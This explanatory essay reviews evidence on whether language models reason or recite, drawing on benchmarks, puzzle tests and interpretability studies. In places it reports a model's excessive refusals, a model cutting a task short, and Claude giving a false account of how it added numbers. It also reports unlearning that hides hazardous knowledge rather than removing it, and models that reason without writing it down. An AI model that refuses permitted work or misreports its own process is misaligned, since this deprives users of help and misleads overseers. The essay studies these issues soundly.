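Researchers have built many tests on this idea. Some change a familiar problem so that remembering and reasoning lead to different answers. Others pose a problem whose answer nobody has published, so the model cannot have memorised it. When a test changes only the numbers in a familiar problem, a model that has memorised just the answer will fail, but one that has memorised the method will still succeed unless the change makes the method wrong.

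### Test questions in the training data

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. For most models, outsiders can only look for indirect signs. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that people did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. The 2024 problems had been online for longer, so contamination would explain the difference.

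A model can also find the right answer through clues that a test's makers overlooked. One benchmark asks what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a falling tree smashes the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A model might choose the roof only because texts mention repaired roofs more often than repaired trees. According to Ananya, Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they made no sense, so that a person could only guess. RoBERTa, an early language model, still chose the right option at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

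Contamination has no sharp boundary. Grzankowski and colleagues think it might reasonably count as contamination too if a test reuses a story problem from the training data with new names. They add that nobody has a good theory of how new a problem must be, and that people also do better on problems similar to ones they have seen before. So we need to ask both whether a test question is new and which kinds of recitation would fail because of the change.

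### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested whether models could carry a skill over to rules they had rarely seen. They describe a task as a function

*f*<sub>w</sub> : *X* → *Y*,

which turns an input, such as two numbers to add, into an output under a set of conditions *w*, such as writing numbers in base 10. An ordinary test varies the input. Their counterfactual tasks keep the general procedure and vary the conditions.

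In base 10, for example, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 100. The 7 and the 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The 2, the 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again. Anyone who understands carrying can work this out, but someone who has only memorised sums in base 10 will say 89.

The researchers gave 11 such tasks to GPT-4 and three other models of the time. These are some of GPT-4's scores when they asked it to work step by step:

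| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules | The change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98.2% | 38.6% | Base 9 |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | 73.5% | 24.8% | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | 87.8% | 53.6% | Knights and bishops swap places |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | 98.8% | 82.7% | Premises contradict common sense |

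GPT-4 scored close to the 50% that guessing would give on the altered chess task, so it had almost no grasp of the altered game. A model might fail because it misread the new rule, so Wu and colleagues also asked easy questions that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of these correctly, so it mostly knew what base 9 was, but it could not reliably add in it.

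GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9. This suggests its skill depended partly on how often each base appeared in its training data. But a model that could only recite would have scored close to zero in base 9, and GPT-4 reached 88.4% there after seeing 16 worked examples. The models that did best under the usual rules also tended to do best under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model can both reason and recite, which seems right.

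They did not test people, many of whom would also add badly in base 9. They could not study model size either, because the companies had not disclosed it. They cite McKenzie and colleagues, who found that on some tasks that contradict the training text, models trained with more computation did worse, apparently because they relied more on that text. This is one of the few findings in which reliance on recitation grows with scale. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found no such reversal in two small models given questions with made-up rules that contradict known facts. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on the altered ones, while one with 3 billion scored 64.2% and 36.0%. The larger model scored higher on both, but each kept about 55% of its original score, so the larger one was no more robust.

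Models from 2026 still show the effect in a milder form. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) copied a database of football transfers and put false entries in the copy, such as the wrong capital for a country or the wrong birth date for a player. They told models to use only the tables provided and asked 214 matched questions about each version. When the answer was in a single cell, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both versions. It did 10 points worse on the false version when it had to link several tables, and 19 points worse when it also had to sort or compare entries. Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5 points on the hardest questions, from 94.6% to 89.2%.

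GPT-5.4-Mini could evidently read and accept a false entry, so its later errors did not come from misunderstanding the instruction. Wang and Liu read the explanations and found that models often began to justify their answers with real-world facts. However, both models are cheaper ones that companies sell alongside their best, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about how events would unfold if some fact were different. None came close to a perfect score, but a perfect answer to such a question is harder to define.

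### School problems with new numbers and useless facts

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled in new names and numbers to produce 50 versions of the set. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, accuracy on the original problems was near the top of the model's range of scores on the new versions. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that the original problems had contaminated the training data. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop in accuracy from the original problems to the new versions was negligible.

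They also argued that the scores varied too much from one version to another for a system that truly reasons. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, did over 12 points better on its best version than on its worst. But chance alone could produce this. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each problem right, the standard deviation of its score on 100 problems is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

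or 4 points. Across 50 versions, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. A pupil who understood arithmetic but made careless mistakes would show the same scatter.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison with proper significance tests on open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It found that changing the names and numbers had no statistically significant effect overall, and that for five models the effect disappeared with every prompt format tested. These results give little evidence that the models were reciting from memory.

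A second experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives better evidence. They added a fact to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across the models, such additions cut accuracy by up to 65%. Accuracy hardly recovered when the researchers first showed a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact.

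The models seem to have learned that every number in a school problem has a use. That is a sensible thing to learn from such problems, and a pupil might also wonder why this one mentions small kiwis. But the question is how many kiwis Oliver has, and subtracting the small ones means ignoring it.

Newer models mostly pass this test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and added irrelevant text, among other changes. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of the much harder AIME problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The open models did fairly well when the benchmark replaced words and failed mainly when it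 scrambled the text or encoded it visually, so much of their drop may reflect trouble reading the problem. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, which the paper discusses as a problem of excessive refusals.

### Puzzles that can be made longer

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The rules are the same for any number of disks, so a player who understands the solution for five knows how to solve the puzzle for ten.

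Shojaee and colleagues used this puzzle and three others to test models that think before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. All the models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five disks nearly every time, but almost never eight or more. Three further results made the collapse look like a failure of understanding. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models thought less, not more, although they had plenty of room to continue. Giving them the solution method did not help. And Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi, but only four in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, even when the full solution took just 11. The researchers suspected that the training data contained fewer examples of the river puzzle.

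Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment didn't measure what it was meant to. The river puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution under the rules, yet the researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve them. This is a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, where a solution exists.

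Lawsen also objected that a complete list of moves becomes too long to write. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. However, most models collapsed before nine disks, and even the nine-disk list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

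Lawsen then asked four models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they could produce the solution in a compact form. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so the models could have reproduced one from memory.

A better explanation for the collapse is that a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete five disks with probability 0.99<sup>31</sup>, or 73%, eight disks with probability 0.99<sup>255</sup>, or 8%, and ten disks about three times in 100,000. Its score collapses even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea with ten disks labelled in random order, so that a memorised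 list of moves would be wrong. The task was to give the first *c* moves, and accuracy fell as *c* grew, along the curve that accumulating errors would produce. This account also explains why giving models the method didn't help, since they already knew it but made mistakes carrying it out. It doesn't explain why they thought less about harder puzzles.

Later models still have trouble with long puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and argues that performance breaks down once a solution needs more steps than a model can keep track of. This limits what a model can do unaided, but a person working without paper would run into the same limit.

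### Textbook problems where the textbook method fails

Making a puzzle longer doesn't change the correct method for solving it, but changing a detail can. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each of 67 textbook problems so that the usual method gave a wrong answer. They call the new versions traps.

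One of the simplest altered problems concerns the wind. The air is 5 °C warmer for every 100 km further east, and the wind blows at 20 metres per second. The original problem has an "east wind", which comes from the east and brings warmer air, so the temperature rises by 0.001 °C per second. The altered version has an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings colder air, so the temperature falls at the same rate. Ran and colleagues tested nine model configurations three times each on the altered version, and 8 of the 27 runs gave the original answer of +0.001 °C per second.

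In another trap, two balls slide towards each other on a frictionless surface while the Earth's rotation pushes them slightly off course. The question is how fast they must travel to just miss each other. The usual method checks only whether they would clear each other at the halfway point. But these balls are large compared with the distance between them, so at the speed this method gives, they collide before reaching that point. The model gave the usual method's answer in 18 of the 27 runs.

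Ran and colleagues had worked out these wrong answers in advance, which makes the test more informative. A model can fail a hard problem for many reasons, but if it returns the exact number the old method gives, it has almost certainly used that method.

They also allowed for general weakness by counting a model's failures only on traps whose original problem that model had solved. The table shows the percentage of those traps that each model failed.

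| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 3% |

The failure rate fell from 36% in the weakest configuration to 3% in the two strongest, and every model tested both with and without thinking failed less often with it. This fits poorly with the critics' second claim, that understanding does not keep pace as models improve. If stronger models were only better at reciting, they should fall for the traps at least as often as weaker ones.

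The low end of the range is less certain than the high end. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if one of the strongest models could solve it. This selection favours the strongest models, so Ran and colleagues treat their 3% as a lower bound. The improvement within the Qwen and DeepSeek families does not depend on the selection, since the researchers used neither family to make the traps.

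The table also doesn't isolate the effect of size. The Qwen models have 9 and 27 billion parameters, but the larger one is also newer. A small model may fall into a trap because it lacks the formula the new case requires. When the researchers removed formulas and constants from the ordinary problems, a 9-billion-parameter model lost 18.5 points and the strongest model they tested lost 1.8. Some of the larger models' advantage on the traps could therefore come from knowledge.

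Changing only the numbers or wording of the original problems made no significant difference to any of the 16 configurations tested. This suggests that even models that fell into many traps had methods that worked for new numbers, and were not just recalling answers, but applied those methods where they no longer held. Ran and colleagues conclude that even the best models lack professional judgement. However, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 96% of the traps with thinking enabled, so that conclusion rests mostly on a few individual problems.

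### When a failure shows a lack of understanding

Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability such as knowing the grammar of a language, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who makes a grammatical mistake still knows the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models and, as Grzankowski and colleagues explain, list three things that could stop a model from showing an ability it has: extra demands in the task, limits on computation, and interference from other processes inside the model.

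Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to poor eyesight, and the mistake is weak evidence about whether the model can count.

They set out the argument from failure in three steps. A model that has an ability should succeed at every kind of task for which the ability is enough. The model being tested fails at one of these kinds of task. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability. They accept that this can be a good argument, but only if the failure has no equally good explanation that is compatible with the model having the ability.

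People's abilities also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. They give the familiar answer because the question resembles a familiar one, much as models do with the surgeon riddle. We don't conclude from this mistake that these people can't understand questions.

The distinction could excuse any failure, since one can always suppose that the model has a hidden competence. It is useful only when the proposed obstacle can be removed. If a model fails because it must write thousands of moves, it should succeed when a short answer is enough. If it misread the rules, it should also fail easy questions about them, which is why Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count in base 9. Failures on the traps are harder to excuse, because neither a refusal nor a lack of space would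 produce the exact answer that the old method gives.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 atmospheric science problems in two formats. Models scored higher when they chose from four options than when they had to compute the answer. Even after a correction for guessing, the gap was 12 to 39 points, depending on the model and on whether the researchers removed faulty questions. A model given options could work out a wrong value and then pick the option nearest to it.

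We also have to say which ability we mean. Someone who adds well in base 10 but not in base 9 may understand addition, or only addition in base 10, depending on how broadly we define the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. If understanding comes in degrees, we don't have to choose between the two descriptions. GPT-4 could use the structure of addition in some cases and not others, and a model that could use it in more cases would understand addition better.

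### Problems with no published answer

A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so a correct solution rules out the strongest form of the critics' view, that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. The model may still have used a memorised method, since an old technique may be enough to solve a new problem.

A single solution is much weaker evidence about how widely a model can use what it knows. Testing that requires many varied cases, and companies announce the problems their systems solve more readily than the ones they fail to solve. A single solution also doesn't show that scale was responsible, unless smaller models attempted the same problem under the same conditions.

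Researchers can get many test cases by writing new questions whose answers they know but that were not in the model's training data. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the gold standard for ruling out contamination. Arithmetic can provide many such questions, because there are far too many long multiplications for anyone to have written them all out.

Dziri and colleagues, whose work Ananya describes, found that GPT-4 and two older models multiplied one- and two-digit numbers perfectly but solved almost no problems with four- and five-digit numbers. They then trained GPT-3, the oldest of the three, on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two digits. It became nearly perfect on the problems it had trained on but did poorly on ones it had not seen. Even when a final answer was right, the intermediate steps could be completely wrong. Small errors that add up could explain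 the failures on long numbers, but they could not explain right answers after wrong steps. Such answers suggest that the model had memorized them.

The newer models that Ran and colleagues tested seem to recite answers much less, though they still do it sometimes. The researchers changed the numbers in 346 of their ordinary textbook problems, and on 12 of these at least two models gave the answer to the original version. Leaving out every suspect problem barely changed the gap between scores on the old and new numbers, so these models must have worked out most of their answers afresh. But the models answered by writing programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. The researchers also could not have detected an advantage of less than about two percentage points on the familiar numbers.

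## Evidence from inside the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might recall the ending of a similar sentence from its training data. The answer is the same either way, so it can't show which happened. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can examine the computation itself and interfere with it, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did with this question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

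### Finding a mechanism and then disrupting it

Each layer of a language model reads a long list of numbers and adds its results to it. Researchers search the model's activity for features, patterns that correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. Single neurons often make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude using 30 million replacement units. Only a few of these units are active at any moment, and many stand for one recognisable idea. The researchers calculated how much each active unit contributed to later ones, dropped the weak links and grouped similar units by hand. The result was a diagram of the steps that may have led to the model's answer.

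In the diagram for Dallas, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The diagram also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin, which is weaker evidence that the model recalls the answer from memory.

The diagram alone can't show that the Texas features help choose the answer. They could become active whenever a text mentions Dallas without affecting what Claude says. The diagram also describes the imitation network, which matches Claude only approximately. The researchers therefore tested the features by changing them in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence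 about Dallas could not have produced the capital of a state that the question never mentioned.

Some of these confirmations are stronger evidence than others. The method holds features at altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer match the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer. They also had to intervene more strongly for some replacements than for others, especially when the replacement was not an American state.

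### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude adds two-digit numbers along two paths at once. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a total near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must too. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so Claude had described a correct method that it had not used. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

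*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested more broadly whether models can report on their own computation. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their reports scored 0.5007. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers, could tell whether there had been a change 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. The models' reports didn't reflect this information, which is another reason not to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can find in it. However, the models were asked about artificial changes, not about how they do ordinary tasks such as addition, and Ferrara cites an earlier experiment in which a large model sometimes noticed such a change. People also give plausible but false accounts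 of how they reached a decision, so a false account doesn't show that a model lacks understanding.

Claude's method is odd but not necessarily worse. A functional definition judges it by whether it works in varied cases, and the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in text that contains no arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6, so the next number would be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which belongs to 1995, counting from 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude changed the year to 1998. The same mechanism therefore worked in quite different settings, as one would expect if Claude could use the structure of addition and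 not merely repeat sums.

Queloz and Beckmann describe mixed findings in Meta's Llama models. Feucht and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. But Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 does arithmetic with rules of thumb that each work only for some numbers. The shared neurons give a reason to expect Llama to succeed on unfamiliar sums, though the rules of thumb may leave gaps.

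### Why a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Lindsey and colleagues also used these tools to study hallucination. They had Claude continue a plain text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it wrote "Pickleball". Claude had no information about anyone of that name, but the name of a sport was a likely continuation. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him.

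Post-training accounts for this difference. Claude has a group of features that lead it to decline a question, and these are active by default when a user asks one. Features for familiar names and topics suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude answers "Basketball" because his name activates the familiar-name features. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so Claude declines to answer. The researchers checked this by activating the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, and Claude named a sport seemingly at random. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

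A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which held back Claude's default of declining, and Claude then gave a plausible title. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. When the researchers strongly suppressed the familiar-name features, Claude eventually declined the Karpathy question too.

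This account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many of the experiments worked only with changes much larger than the model's natural activity. The account also doesn't show whether errors of this kind become more or less common as models grow, since a larger model may recognise more names but also know more about each of them.

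### Many mechanisms behind one answer

Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models normally work through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which they call polyphony. They compare a model to a jury that has no leader and whose members are replaced every day. Each new panel works from earlier panels' notes, some shrewd and some mistaken, but the jury still has to give one verdict.

Much of their evidence comes from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. In one task, the model must complete a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone. The correct answer is Mary, and certain components copy her name into the output. If researchers suppress one of these components, later ones take over the copying. Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, penalising each search for reusing connections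 found earlier. They found several sets with little overlap. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single place where a model understands something.

Queloz and Beckmann propose a criterion that fits such a system. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from what they call sound circuitry. These are mechanisms that match the structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers across a stated range of cases. The model must contain such circuitry, the case must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. The circuitry can consist of several crude mechanisms that succeed only together, and it need not be the same each time. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry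 controls the model's output.

On this view, one failure reveals little about what a model contains. Some models have a circuit that detects whether an argument is valid from its form alone. They may still reject a valid argument about apples being "vegetations", because other mechanisms respond to the implausible premises and outweigh the circuit. Rai and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in models that had to balance brackets. They could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening the reliable mechanisms, so the models already had the means to do the task. Deliberate attempts to remove knowledge can also leave it in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge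 rather than remove it.

A single success can also mislead. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, using data in which certain actors' names were associated with positive or negative reviews. The model classified the reviews reliably, but it used the names to do so. Replacing a name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed its answer.

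Queloz and Beckmann apply this to GPT-4o, which could explain a rhyme scheme but not follow it. They suggest that the model may have had working mechanisms for rhyme that failed to control its writing. That is possible, but a bad rhyme can't show it. Even if the model had them, by their own criterion it didn't understand what it was doing in that case, because those mechanisms didn't control the output. A developer may be able to bring out a hidden ability with more post-training or more room for thinking, but that doesn't help someone who has to rely on the answer now.

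Evidence from inside a model can mislead in similar ways. If researchers find a sound circuit for a task and later see that it is inactive, the model may be using a different circuit instead. A crude shortcut they find may be part of a better method, like Claude's rough estimate of 92.

A model that answers correctly can be shown to fail this criterion only if researchers say in advance what the answer should depend on, then intervene to see what it does depend on. In the film reviews, for example, a model fails if its answer depends on the cast instead of the reviewer's opinion. Without such a test, a defender could always claim that some sound combination of mechanisms was at work, since any combination can count and it can change from case to case. Calling a circuit sound would then add little to saying that the model has been right so far.

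Freeborn describes a similar condition in deep learning systems generally and calls it fractured understanding. Such systems capture real regularities, but in many fragments that each work locally, and often in terms that don't match the natural variables of the subject. Queloz and Beckmann object that "fractured" implies a lost unity, whereas parallel mechanisms can make a system more robust. GPT-2 supports their point about robustness, because a backup mechanism keeps it working when another fails. But if understanding means replacing many cases with a rule, a model that needs dozens of local rules for one subject understands it less well than a model that needs one.

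### Maps and orbits

Some researchers have asked whether a model that predicts well has a coherent picture of what it predicts. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model from scratch on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, it had to predict the next turn. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, nearly all its turns were legal, but some of its routes made sense only on an impossible map, where streets labelled north-west faced east or jumped over other streets. When the researchers forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time, the model's performance fell sharply. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map of ...".

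Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas have since disputed this. They report recovering an accurate map of Manhattan from the model's internal activity, and say the errors arise later, when the model tracks the taxi's position on the map. The model locates the taxi correctly on journeys like those in training, but its record of the position is too weak on detours or when the destination is twice as far away as in training. Noise then builds up until the wrong intersection becomes active, and the model makes an illegal turn.

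If this diagnosis is right, it was wrong to infer from the impossible routes that the model had no map. The reply comes from proponents of the parallel-mechanisms view, which it supports, and other researchers have yet to test it. It also doesn't show that the model understands navigation in the ordinary sense. A driver who has memorised the map but loses track of the car's position after a few diversions can't find the way, though that driver needs different help from one who never learned the streets.

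In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test on orbits, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model to predict the paths of planets, which it learned to do well, and then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets. This would be easy for someone who understood that the paths result from Newton's law of gravity, but the forces the model predicted did not follow that law. The researchers concluded that it had learned rules of thumb for the task rather than the mechanics behind it.

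Short further training shows which knowledge a model readily uses, but the model may represent more than that, as the dispute over the taxi model suggests. Expecting a model to recover Newton's law of gravity is also a high standard. Kepler described orbits as ellipses without that law, and on Freeborn's account he still understood more than Brahe did with his tables. A model could likewise have learned the shape of orbits, which is real structure, without representing force.

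### Whether larger models are better organised inside

The evidence so far on whether this organisation improves with size is indirect. To test it more directly, researchers would have to trace the same tasks in several models that differ only in size and count how often reliable mechanisms control the answers.

Lindsey and colleagues made one comparison between a larger and a smaller model. They took paragraphs in English with French and Chinese translations and recorded which features each version activated. If *A* is the set of features active for a paragraph in one language and *B* the set active for its translation, the overlap is

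|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. In the middle layers, the overlap was well above that for unrelated paragraphs, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model. The difference was largest for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. These shared features also affect the output. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small", the researchers replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using.

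This fits the idea that larger models represent more of a text's meaning independently of its wording. But comparing two models can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them, and sharing features across languages is only one way a model's internal representations can be well organised.

Theory gives some reason to expect improvement. Large networks can generalise well even when they have room to memorise their data, though it once seemed obvious that they would memorise it and generalise badly. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment in which large networks perfectly learned random labels, which is possible only by memorising, but the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. Later work found that as networks grow, their errors on new data can fall, rise around the size at which they first fit the training data perfectly, and then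 fall again.

Queloz and Beckmann collect several possible explanations for why larger models might form more general mechanisms. Extra parameters may give training more ways out of a poor solution. Simple solutions may also make up a larger share of the possible parameter settings in a bigger network, so training is more likely to find one. And a larger network may have room for mechanisms that handle rare tasks, while a smaller one uses its capacity for common tasks. They acknowledge that a model able to form general mechanisms may not form them or rely on them.

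More training computation can move a network from memorising examples to using a rule, without adding parameters. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, like hours on a clock. At first it seemed only to have memorised its examples, but after much longer training it could solve problems it had not seen. Nanda and colleagues later worked out that such a network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, so the sum starts again after a full turn. The network had also become simpler inside. This is one of the clearest known cases of memorisation giving way to a rule, but the network was small and trained on a single, perfectly regular task.

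### What the methods miss

Evidence of this kind would help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances. This answer came from features representing preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder, the other diagnosis it had represented.

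Another case was less clear. A man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, a good question because it helps to distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the diagram showed only weak links between the man's symptoms and the features for a blocked artery, and the researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared the two diagnoses.

The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in these cases, the diagrams capture a small fraction of what the model computes. They also don't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on, although in some cases that choice turned out to be the crucial step. Such results show that a mechanism exists in a particular model, but they can't show how often the model's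 good answers come from sound mechanisms. Measuring that would require a fair sample of its answers.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so reading what a model writes reveals less about how it reached its answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar shift in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Nanda, Engels and colleagues.

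One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a set of the model's internal numbers in words, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close to the original numbers, the description must contain much of the information in them. But the training doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a fluent description could be more convincing than accurate. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

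In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. If they are right, researchers could study large models directly, without first training a second model to imitate them. But clearer neurons in a larger model may not be due to its size. Cammarata describes an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons until changes to the design made 99 to 100% of them interpretable, with the same size and training data. An interpretable neuron can also be part of a bad method, such as judging film reviews by the actors they name.

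Outside researchers can run these experiments only on open models, as Ferrara did. For the strongest closed models, they depend on reports that companies publish with new releases. Queloz and Beckmann note that these reports increasingly include evidence about internal mechanisms, but the companies decide which mechanisms to examine and what to publish.

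## Scoring wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

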